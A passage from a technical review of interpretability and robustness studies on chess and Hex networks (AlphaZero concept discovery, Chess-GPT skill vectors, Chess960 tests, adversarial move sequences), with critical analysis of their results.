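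The queen can be taken in all twelve cases, which is striking, but it would be more informative to know how often it can be taken across the whole scoring set, and how large the probe's errors usually are when it can. This would be easy to check, because the researchers already had a yes-or-no concept for whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen.

They acknowledge that their probes show correlation but don't establish that the network uses a concept to choose its moves. They also note that they examined the network without the search AlphaZero normally runs before moving, which can change the move, and that their results are far from a complete account of the system. Scores for most concepts stop rising halfway through the network, so they suggest that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts.

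### Looking for concepts that people lack

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and human players don't, which required AlphaZero's own games as well as human ones.

Schut and colleagues ran the network on positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's own games. For each source and layer, they stacked the activations in a matrix, with one row per position, and computed its rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary, and they treat it as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

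A layer with only three activations is enough to show what the rank measures.

| Position | Source | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Human | (0, 3, 0) |
| 3 | Human | (1, 1, 0) |
| 4 | AlphaZero | (0, 1, 2) |

The three human positions have rank 2, because the third activation is always zero and position 3 is a mixture of the other two. Adding the AlphaZero position raises the rank to 3. If a concept depends on the third activation, a probe fitted only on the human positions can't discover this. The weight on that activation doesn't affect the probe's predictions for these positions, so a sparsity penalty sets it to zero. More human positions of the same kind won't help, but a probe fitted on both sources could find the dependence.

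Schut and colleagues used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank. AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than the human games at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and at layer 23, which is in the part that proposes moves. The researchers therefore searched for new concepts in those two layers.

In the raw input, AlphaZero's games had a lower rank than the human ones. Schut and colleagues conclude that the difference is not explained by AlphaZero's games containing more varied positions, as they might if they lasted longer. This evidence supports their conclusion, but input rank is a blunt measure of variety. It depends mostly on which pieces ever stand on which squares, and much less on how the pieces combine, so two sets of games could have the same input rank even if one contained far more kinds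 of attack or pawn structure.

Training data could also explain some of the gap. AlphaZero was trained on its own games, so its layers may spread those positions along more directions than human ones, even if its games contain no ideas that people lack. Repeating the comparison in a network trained on human games would help test this. If human positions had the higher rank there, the measure would be reflecting which games a network was trained on.

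### From search to a chess lesson

To find individual concepts, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search, which explores possible continuations before each move. From a starting position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with one that the search had rated clearly worse. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those at the same depth in the worse line. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

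$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad\text{for all } t\le T$$

where $T$ is the length of the line. In other words, they look for a sparse direction along which every position in the good line scores at least as high as its counterpart in the bad one. (A working version needs some minimum gap, since otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.) Some plans work by preventing something, so they also consider the reverse inequality. They add further worse lines that branch off later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by chance.

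This calculation uses no human labels. The positions are also unusual because many come from lines that AlphaZero considered and rejected, so they may never occur in its actual games, let alone in human ones.

A direction found in this way could still be meaningless or already familiar to people, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. They trained another AI agent on positions that illustrate the concept and checked whether it improved faster on similar positions, which random vectors would not achieve. The second tests for novelty by keeping only vectors that contain information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games, so it needs positions from both.

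In one example, White is attacking a weakened black king. Most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

They then tried to teach such concepts to four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions. The players chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and then tried further positions. After the lesson they found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested they understood and appreciated the plans.

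The result suggests that these directions correspond to something that strong players can use. It is weaker evidence that the players learned the particular concepts. Only four players took part, and someone who studies a series of AlphaZero's moves may pick up a general tip, such as to consider quiet moves more seriously. A further study could test this by showing some players AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions and checking whether they improve as much.

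It is also hard to infer that a concept is new to people from its absence in their games. Grandmasters may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky or takes too long to calculate under time pressure. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They conjecture that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. If so, a fixed set of human games may contain every idea AlphaZero uses but lack the positions in which AlphaZero combines them.

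### Building boards for Hex

Hex is much simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Stones never move or leave the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* used boards built for each concept it studied instead of positions from games. It applied both probes and behavioural tests to an AlphaZero network trained on Hex.

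The bridge, a standard Hex pattern, shows why this can be useful. Two stones of the same colour form a bridge if they don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. A probe can test whether the activations indicate a bridge. A behavioural test can put an enemy stone in one of the two cells and check whether the system replies in the other.

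Building boards gives the researcher control over everything else in the position. For example, the researcher can make a matching board without the bridge by moving an enemy stone from a distant part of the board into one of the two shared cells. This is safer than adding a stone, which might let a probe succeed by counting stones, as probably happened with the unreachable tic-tac-toe boards. Moving a stone keeps the count the same, so the probe has to detect a difference in where the stones stand.

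Checking that a constructed Hex board is reachable is also easy. If the numbers of stones fit the order of turns and neither side has completed a chain, the players could have placed the stones in any alternating order without ending the game early. Checking a chess position is much harder because pieces move and are captured. But a reachable Hex board can still be unlike any in the network's training games. For example, strong players would almost never produce a board with stones scattered randomly around one bridge.

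*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* notes that human games, like constructed boards, are off-distribution for AlphaZero. Replacing the constructed boards with human games would therefore have exchanged one kind of distribution shift for another, and given up control over which concepts appear and how often.

### When search gets there before the network

Probes and behavioral tests sometimes gave different results. The Hex researchers found that AlphaZero's search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them, so for part of training the full system can respond correctly to a pattern that a probe can't yet read from the network's activations.

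The way AlphaZero learns makes this order plausible. The search tries out moves and replies, guided by the network's estimates, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected. When the search finds a good reply that the network did not predict, later training can teach the network to predict it. A low probe score at an early checkpoint is therefore evidence about the network alone, not about how well AlphaZero plays with search.

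The apparent size of this gap could depend heavily on the choice of boards. Suppose a bridge is the last link in a chain across the board, and the opponent has just taken one of its two cells. The correct reply wins at once, so a search that looks one move ahead can find it without any learned concept of a bridge. If the same bridge is in the middle of a nearly empty board, the benefit of the correct reply may not appear until many moves later, and the search must rely much more on what the network has learned. A test set full of nearly finished games would therefore make the search seem to reflect knowledge of bridges very early in training.

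The best layer to probe also depends on the concept. In the Hex network, concepts about short-term planning near the end of the game were easiest to read in the final layers, and those about long-term planning in the middle layers. A researcher who probed only the final layers would probably underestimate what the network encodes about long-term plans, even with better boards for those concepts.

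## Chess models started from unfamiliar positions

Chess-GPT, a move-sequence model that Karvonen trained on human games, scores about 70% against the weakest level of Stockfish, but only 17% when each game opens with 20 random moves. The drop resembles the Othello detours, where a few odd moves were enough to disrupt a network trained on human games. But Karvonen recovered about half of the lost performance by adding a fixed list of numbers to Chess-GPT's activations, so the network still had at least some of the missing skill.

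### Chess-GPT on ordinary games

Karvonen trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer chess model on the same games from the website Lichess. He then fitted linear probes for the board and player skill. The skill probe predicts whether a player is weak (rated below 1550 Elo) or strong (above 2050).

| Network | Board probe accuracy | Skill probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
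| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained control | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained control | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Empty squares don't account for the high board scores. Karvonen also reports an F1 score for each type of piece. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the probe misses pieces or predicts pieces that aren't there. It is at least 0.97 for every type in the trained networks, compared with 0.47 to 0.68 in the untrained ones.

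These results may also help explain why the best probe of the human-game Othello network was wrong about 9.4% of tiles. Karvonen suspected that this network was trained on too few games, and used about 120 times as many for chess. The accuracy of the chess board probes is consistent with that explanation. It at least shows that a network trained on purposeful human play can still encode the board in a form that a linear probe can decode.

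The skill probe shows again how much a score depends on the choice of games. Karvonen first tried to predict White's exact rating from turns 25 to 35. The average error was 150 points for the trained network and 215 for an untrained one, not a large gap. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was usually close. Leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050 made the difference between the networks clearer, but the resulting 90.5% score is for an easier task than judging a typical Lichess player.

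Karvonen also tested whether the network uses the encoded board. In 5,000 positions, he identified the piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. For the 16-layer network, the share of moves that were legal on the board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. So there is good evidence that Chess-GPT encodes and uses the board in ordinary games.

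### Twenty random moves and a skill vector

Karvonen had each network play 5,000 games against Stockfish from the normal start and another 5,000 after 20 random moves. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. The 16-layer network's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the 8-layer network's fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen suggests that the model's weak play from unfamiliar positions has little to do with missing knowledge. Chess-GPT learned to predict the next character of a game, not to win. If a game begins with 20 senseless moves, the players are probably weak, so a good predictor should expect more weak moves.

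To test this, he computed a skill vector. He averaged the activations at a given layer over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, using turns 25 to 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{a}_{\text{weak}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the list of 512 activations at that layer while the network plays, $x'$ is the edited list, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. For the 16-layer network, editing layers 11 to 15 with $\alpha = 0.1$ worked best. Karvonen made the edit at every character of the game. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it should make the network play worse.

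| Network and start | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The 16-layer network lost 52.9 points because of the random moves, and the vector restored 26.5 of them, or 50%. For the 8-layer network, it restored 15.6 of the 33.9 points lost, or 46%.

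A vector built from the skill probe's weights did almost as well in the larger network, scoring 42.2%, but reached only 24.7% in the smaller one.

### What the recovery proves

The skill vector is the same in every game, so it can't contain information about where the pieces stand. The network must have computed from the moves any information about a particular position that it needed to play better. The recovered points are therefore good evidence that the network could play these positions better than it did.

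It is a little harder to show that the network was imitating weak players. The vector might simply improve its play everywhere. In that case we would expect similar gains from both kinds of start, once we allow for the fact that a point of score is harder to gain at some levels than at others. A score $s$ against an opponent corresponds to an Elo difference of

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

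By this formula, the vector raises the 16-layer network's rating by about 23 Elo points from the normal start and about 232 after random moves. For the 8-layer network, the gains are 36 and 155. This pattern matches the imitation account, in which the network has much more to gain where it predicts weak play. Karvonen adds that the average player in the training games is rated 1690, above the network's own level, so the network may already be playing about as well as it can in ordinary games.

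In games from the normal start, subtracting the vector gives a score of 11.9%, even lower than the score after random moves. So a push towards weak play is enough to cause a drop in score this large without unfamiliar positions.

Karvonen's other evidence is less convincing. He ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as weak play. But the probe had only two possible labels, and he had fitted it to human games. Unless he balanced the two classes, weak players were probably more common than strong ones, so "weak" may have been the probe's default output for anything strange. Running the probe on other unusual games, such as ones where strong players chose an odd opening, would help test this.

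A further test could separate the effect of strange moves from that of strange positions. After 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Ng1 Ng8, the board is the same as at the start, but hardly any strong player would begin this way. If Chess-GPT also played worse after wasted moves like these, the cause would have to be the list of moves and not the position.

### What the unrecovered half may mean

The other half of the loss could reflect a real lack of knowledge. After random moves, the network may no longer represent the board correctly, or it may represent the board correctly but evaluate the position badly. A board probe could help distinguish these explanations, but Karvonen reports the probe's 99.6% score for ordinary human games and gives no score for games with random openings. The obvious next experiment would be to score that probe on random-start games and then refit it on them.

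The edit may also be too crude. Karvonen notes that it has no effect if $\alpha$ is too small and makes the network output random characters if $\alpha$ is too large. The vector comes from human games, so its direction may be slightly wrong after a random opening, just as a probe fitted on positions from one source can fail on positions from another.

Some of the loss may be unrecoverable because random moves can leave one side far ahead. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) generated 500 positions by playing ten random moves per side, which is probably the same procedure. The two sides had nearly equal material on average, but each side's total had a standard deviation of more than two pawns. If the two totals vary independently, a gap of about three pawns, or one knight, would be normal.

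Lopsided starting positions should favour each player about equally often, which pulls scores towards 50%, so they can't explain the fall to 17%. But they lower the score that counts as a full recovery. If three in ten starting positions were already decided, split evenly between the players, a network at full strength would score about 64% instead of 70%. The vector would then have restored 56% of the avoidable loss.

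### Shuffled starting positions

Chess-GPT can't play from an arbitrary starting position because its input is a list of moves that always begins from the standard one. Researchers can test other starting positions with transformers that receive the board as a line of text. The studies of such models described here measure the moves the models play and don't train probes on their activations. They can therefore show that a model plays worse in unfamiliar positions, but not whether it encodes them differently.

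A common test is Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, the king must stand between the rooks, and Black's pieces mirror White's. The resulting positions are unfamiliar but nearly as fair as the normal start. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) used Stockfish to evaluate all 960 starts and found that White's average advantage was 0.33 pawns, compared with 0.28 for the normal start.

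In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how Stockfish would rate each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. Their smallest model, with 9 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2054 in ordinary fast games but only 1539 in Chess960. They concluded that Chess960 positions differed too much from the training data for their models.

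Losing memorised openings probably isn't the whole explanation. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the model saw the normal starting position and the popular openings only a handful of times.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained a 270-million-parameter model to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing from the training data all positions that can only arise when a pawn is promoted, such as those with three white queens. They tested it on several sets of about 1,000 positions each.

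| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Games with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Starts with the pieces in any order | 97.0% | 22.8% |
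| Many white knights and rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model clearly learned more than a list of familiar positions. Its score on Chess960 starting positions is less impressive than it looks, though, because pawn moves are legal however the pieces behind them are arranged, so a program that always moved the d-pawn two squares would score 100%.

The model did something close to this. Mészáros and colleagues list its first moves from the 959 shuffled starts. It made 851 legal pawn moves, including 695 two-square pushes of the d-pawn or c-pawn, and 74 legal knight moves. That leaves 34 moves, which matches the 3.55% that were illegal. So when the model moved something other than a pawn, its move was illegal in 34 of 108 cases, or 31%. Some of these may have been habitual knight moves from squares that no longer held a knight, but the list doesn't show this.

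Agreement with Stockfish is also hard to compare across the sets. Puzzles usually have only one good move, while a starting position has several. With a dozen knights on the board, there may be many ways to win, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Why the two Chess960 studies disagree

Model size explains little of the disagreement. Ruoss and colleagues found that their larger models were stronger at ordinary chess, but they tested only the smallest on Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues trained a model 30 times as large as that smallest one, yet its Lichess rating in ordinary blitz was only 1493. They trained it on about 525 million best moves, whereas Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on 15.3 billion evaluations of individual moves.

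Legality matters more, because the two studies treat it differently. The 9-million-parameter model evaluates only moves from a list of legal ones, so it can't make an illegal move, however strange the position. Its low rating therefore isn't evidence that it hasn't learned the rules. Mészáros and colleagues let their model choose any move, legal or not, and based most of their positive conclusion on how often it chose a legal one.

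The two studies largely agree on playing strength. In a tournament against five weak levels of Stockfish, the larger model scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. Its rating fell from +88 to −110 on a scale where the six players average zero. It did worse in Chess960 even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so the model never had to handle the most unfamiliar part of the game.

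In these tournaments, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal in ordinary chess and 99.36% in Chess960. If every move carries the same risk, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 is about 3% in ordinary chess and 23% in Chess960. Illegal moves could therefore account for some of the lost strength, depending on how the tournaments penalised them.

The model's Lichess rating was no lower in Chess960 (1571) than in ordinary bullet games (1550), but the opponents were very different. Their average rating was 1572 in bullet and 2041 in Chess960, and humans were the opponents in 14% of the bullet games and 57% of the Chess960 games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and so become weaker when the pieces are shuffled.

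The model scored 30% in its Chess960 games against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would normally indicate a rating of about 1890. The opponents' ratings may have varied so much that the average is misleading. Either way, the similar Lichess ratings are weak evidence that the model plays both games equally well, and the smaller model's fall of 515 points isn't directly comparable with the tournament result.

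### Randomly placed pieces and the excess of checks

Pleiss and colleagues tested language models that had not been trained specifically for chess. They gave each model a written description of a position and asked for the best move. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in autumn 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

The chess models were tested on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The positions in the second set were reached by playing ten random moves per side. For the third, a program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Every model made the fewest illegal moves on the first set and the most on the third.

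Pleiss and colleagues consider this their best evidence that the models don't apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions, since the rules are the same on every board. But some rules matter much more often on the random boards.

| Source | Player to move is in check | Average number of legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 0.4% | 26.3 |
| Ten random moves per side | 3.4% | 31.2 |
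| Randomly placed pieces | 54.0% | 19.8 |

Queens, rooks and bishops attack along whole lines, so randomly placed pieces often attack a king. The program rejected boards where the player who had just moved was in check, which is illegal, but kept boards where the player to move was in check.

A chess player can normally move any piece in its usual way, provided this doesn't expose the king, but a player in check must move the king to safety, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. Suppose the pieces could make 30 moves in their usual way and only three would end the check. A model that didn't account for the check and picked one of the 30 at random would play an illegal move 90% of the time. If the king were not in check and none of the moves would expose it to attack, the same model would never play an illegal move.

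The models' results follow this pattern. Let $c$ be the share of positions in check, $r_{\text{check}}$ the rate of illegal moves in those positions, and $r_{\text{free}}$ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$r = c\,r_{\text{check}} + (1-c)\,r_{\text{free}}$$

With this we can estimate what would happen on random boards if only 0.4% of them were in check, as in the familiar set. The next table does so for the weakest and strongest models. (Pleiss and colleagues give the rates without check as a range, but its two ends fit these models' totals.)

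| Model | Illegal in check | Illegal without check | Overall, 54% in check | Overall, 0.4% in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.3% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 21.9% | 0.9% | 12.2% | 1.0% |

Across the models, positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards. The 57% is only slightly above the share of boards that are in check. The excess of checks accounts for almost all the illegal moves by GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. It hardly matters for GPT-3.5, which fails in nearly all positions.

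Checks don't explain the whole effect. Among positions without check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rises from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% on the random boards. Unfamiliarity could be the reason, but the random boards also have much less material, and their number of legal moves varies far more.

It is also unclear whether the models handle checks worse on random boards than in familiar positions, because only two of the 500 familiar positions have a check. A fairer test would compare several hundred positions in check from master games with random boards in check that have similar numbers of pieces and legal moves.

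Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude Opus to 1,024 tokens per answer. On the random boards, 40% of its answers hit this limit, compared with none on familiar positions. They counted a cut-off answer as illegal if it contained no legal move. Excluding all cut-off answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3%, although the remaining positions may be easier.

Changing the source of positions would also change the base rate of the property being probed. A probe that always predicted that the player to move is not in check would be right 99.6% of the time on the familiar positions and 46% of the time on the random boards.

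An unfamiliar set of positions can also make the rules easier to follow. Mészáros and colleagues built boards with many white knights and rooks, where White is always to move. Black has only a king, so White can't be in check and no white piece can be pinned to its king. These boards look at least as strange as boards with randomly placed pieces, but the rules that caused most of the trouble for GPT-5 almost never apply to them.

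## Chess models tested with adversarial move sequences

Balogh and Jelasity search for positions that a chess model handles badly, whereas random openings and shuffled pieces only produce unfamiliar ones. They compare a network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess with one trained on 10 million random games. In ordinary games, 99.85% of the Lichess network's moves and 99.86% of the random-game network's moves are legal. But when a program chooses its moves to provoke an illegal reply, the Lichess network plays an illegal move in about 39% of games and the random-game network in 97%.

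So human games seem to produce the sounder network, the reverse of the Othello result. But the gap depends on which mistakes we count and how long the games last, and the Lichess network does much worse when the openings are random.

### Six sets of games and four ways to train

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, one for each combination of four training objectives and their six sets of random, human and engine games. Each network has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. The smaller human set comes from Millionbase, a collection of high-quality games. In the engine games, Stockfish plays against engines of varying strength.

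The networks read a move such as e2e4 as two tokens, the starting square and the destination. The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction, which trains the network to predict the move the player made. The second objective trains it to predict a distribution over all legal moves. Every square with a movable piece gets the same probability for the first token, and every legal destination of the chosen piece gets the same probability for the second. At the start of a game, ten of White's pieces can move and each has two possible destinations, so every opening move gets 1/10 × 1/2 = 5%. The second objective lets a network trained on human games learn about legal moves that good players avoid.

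The remaining two objectives combine each of these with a linear board probe trained jointly with the network, so that training also rewards the network for making the board readable to the probe.

Balogh and Jelasity test only for soundness, meaning consistently legal play. They don't require more because it is impossible in general to learn from examples alone to produce all the legal sequences and no others, even for fairly simple formal languages. Soundness alone is achievable in theory, under reasonable assumptions.

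### Five opponents

Each test game begins with ten moves, five by each player, from one of the network's own training games. A program then plays White, and the network plays Black and always picks its most probable token. The program succeeds if the network makes an illegal move or predicts that the game has ended when it hasn't. Balogh and Jelasity repeat this from 1,000 different openings for each network.

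The program must also play legal moves. After the sequence $s$, it gives each legal move $a$ a score $f(s,a)$ and plays the move with the highest score. Each of the five opponents uses a different scoring rule. In the table, $M(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gives $a$ after $s$, and $sa$ is $s$ followed by $a$.

| Opponent | Score of a legal move $a$ |
|---|---|
| Illegal-reply attack | $\max_{b\notin W(sa)} M(b\mid sa)$, the highest probability of any one illegal reply |
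| Probe attack | $\mathcal{L}_B(sa)$, the error of the board probe after the move |
| Least expected move | $-M(a\mid s)$ |
| Most expected move | $M(a\mid s)$ |
| Random move | A random number |

Choosing the move to which the network assigns the lowest probability is the adversarial detour that Vafa and colleagues used in Othello. An opponent that chooses the most probable move is hardly an adversary, because it lets the network play both sides and only corrects White's illegal moves.

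Even the illegal-reply attack can miss a chance to force a mistake. Suppose White can choose between two moves. After the first, the network gives 45% to an illegal reply and 50% to a legal one. After the second, it gives 30% to an illegal reply and at most 20% to any other. The program picks the first move because 45% is more than 30%, and the network replies legally, although the second move would have drawn an illegal reply. When Balogh and Jelasity instead scored moves by the total probability of all illegal replies, the program succeeded in 48.1% of games against the Lichess network, up from about 39%. Success rates like these are therefore lower bounds on how often an attacker could force a mistake from the same openings.

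### Ordinary accuracy and forced mistakes

Every network trained on the largest random set, the engine games or the Lichess games makes legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. The next table compares two of these networks, both trained by next-token prediction.

| | 10 million random games | 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in ordinary games | 99.86% | 99.85% |
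| Games lost to the illegal-reply attack | 97.2% | about 39% |
| To the probe attack | 54.1% | about 6% |
| To the least expected move | 51.6% | about 7% |
| To random moves | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| To the most expected move | 17.2% | 28.7% |

A network with a constant 0.15% risk of an illegal move on each turn would make at least one in about 5% of games in which it moved 35 times. The illegal-reply attack succeeds far more often than that against both networks, so neither is sound, and their illegal moves must be concentrated in positions that ordinary games seldom reach. Most probing studies score networks on ordinary positions and would miss nearly all of these.

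The Lichess network's advantage is less certain. Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 networks with the newer LLaMA architecture, and the illegal-reply attack beat the LLaMA network trained on Lichess games in 65.9% of games. The ranking can also reverse. When the original networks choose at random among their four most probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, the most-expected-move opponent succeeds in 62.3% of games against the Lichess network and 31.5% against the random-game network.

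### Wrong predictions that the game is over

In many of the program's successes, the network predicts the end-of-game token too early instead of an illegal move.

| Network and opponent | All successes | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-game, illegal-reply attack | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% |
| Random-game, random moves | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% |
| Random-game, most expected move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
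| Lichess, random moves | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Lichess, most expected move | 28.7% | 3.0% | 21.2% | 4.5% |

(The last column is the difference between the published total and its two published parts.)

Against the illegal-reply attack, fewer than half of the random-game network's games end in an illegal move. When White plays the move the network rates most likely, the Lichess network's failures are also mostly wrong endings, but these are easier to excuse. In 70% of its training games, the players stop before the rules end the game, usually because one of them resigns after a serious mistake. A network that predicts the end of the game at such a moment correctly predicts what people do. Balogh and Jelasity still count this as a violation of the rules and suggest that the network has overfitted to the premature endings in its data.

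The random games contain no resignations, so the random-game network's wrong endings need another explanation. Part of it may be how Balogh and Jelasity selected the games. They removed every game longer than 150 moves, and the remaining random games average 97. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark for tracking the state of a chess game, sets no such limit, and its random games average 328 moves. A position in the shorter games is therefore more than three times as likely to be the last one in its game. A network trained on them might be too likely to predict checkmate when, for example, White gives a check that leaves Black only one legal reply. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by counting how many of the wrong endings follow a check.

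The random-game network is better at recognising real endings. Balogh and Jelasity gave the networks games that end in checkmate or stalemate and tested whether they predicted the end after the last move and nowhere before it. The random-game network did so in 68% of games and the Lichess network in 31%.

### Games that last too long

When the random-game network plays against random moves, illegal moves and wrong endings account for only 25.7 of the 67.3 points, although Balogh and Jelasity describe them as the only two ways for the program to succeed.

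Most of the failures not recorded as illegal moves or wrong endings probably happen around move 150, the length of the longest training games. Many of the networks suddenly become very unreliable beyond this point. These failures also make up a large share of the total where games run long. For example, the Lichess network trained to predict all legal moves fails in 91.4% of games against random moves, but illegal moves and wrong endings account for only 16.7 percentage points of this. Its games last 132 moves on average after the ten-move opening, which brings them close to move 150.

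How long a game lasts depends on how the network plays. Against random moves, the Lichess network's games last only 50 moves after the opening, presumably because it soon checkmates its opponent. The random-game network doesn't play to win, and its games last 107 moves, so it has more chances to make a mistake and more often reaches the point where its training games stopped.

We can correct for the number of chances by dividing the share of games with an illegal move by the average number of moves that the network made, which is half of the moves after the opening:

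$$\text{Lichess: } \frac{0.049}{25.2} \approx 0.19\%, \qquad \text{random-game: } \frac{0.093}{53.3} \approx 0.17\%$$

If we leave out the unclassified failures, the two networks are about equally likely to break the rules on each move against a random opponent. The large gap between 10.7% and 67.3% comes from wrong endings and from the length of the games. The Lichess network does have an advantage when White plays the move that the network being tested rates most likely. By the same calculation, its rate is then 0.07% per move, compared with 0.26% for the random-game network.

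### Random openings

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess network looked sound because it tends to return games to familiar lines. It gives high probability to a few strategically good moves, so unusual positions seldom arise. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with 1,000 random legal ones that do not occur in the training games.

| Opponent | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
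|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-reply attack | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Least expected move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Probe attack | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Most expected move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

The rise in the first row is good evidence that the 39% depended on both the choice of openings and the network. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the rules in their general form.

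Predicted resignations probably don't explain the early rise in the first row. Random openings might produce hopeless positions in which the Lichess network predicts a resignation, but this should also help the most-expected-move opponent, since most of its successes from familiar openings were wrong endings. Its success rate instead falls from 28.7% to 20.3% after 20 random moves.

Length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The familiar opening lasts 10 moves, while the random ones last from 20 to 60. Lichess games average 70 moves, so a network that starts after 60 random moves has to play much of the game at move numbers that are uncommon in its training data. The step from 10 familiar to 20 random moves is the most convincing, because ten extra moves seem too few to explain a rise of 28 points. In the later steps, the positions become stranger as the move numbers rise. Starting some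 games from 20, 40 and 60 moves of real Lichess games would separate the two effects.

The random openings also don't settle which network is sounder. Random openings are familiar to the random-game network, so its 97.2% failure rate is best compared with the Lichess network's 66.7% after 20 random moves. By this comparison, the Lichess network fails less often, even on the other network's kind of opening. But if we count only illegal moves, the random-game network fails in 44.5% of games, and the Lichess network's rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many of its failures are wrong endings. Testing the random-game network from human openings would also help.

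Karvonen's *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* offers a partial parallel, in which Chess-GPT seemed to predict weak play after random openings. That could explain bad moves, but it explains illegal ones less easily, since even weak players make only legal moves in the training games.

### Separating length from unfamiliar play

Walker and Lyons measured the effects of length and unfamiliar play more directly. They trained networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the exact state of the game after every move. The state consists of 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for things like castling rights and the move number, and an answer is correct only if all 75 labels are. Because the networks are trained to report the board, this test needs no separate probe.

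They scored each network on human games, on full-length random games, and on random games cut to match the lengths of the human games exactly. The results for the largest transformer (the type of network Balogh and Jelasity use) show how much random play and game length each affect the score.

| Scoring games | Average length | Exact state right | Whole game without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 69 moves | 99.96% | 99.61% |
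| Random, cut to human lengths | 69 moves | 97.38% | 76.62% |
| Random, full length | 328 moves | 72.93% | 4.87% |

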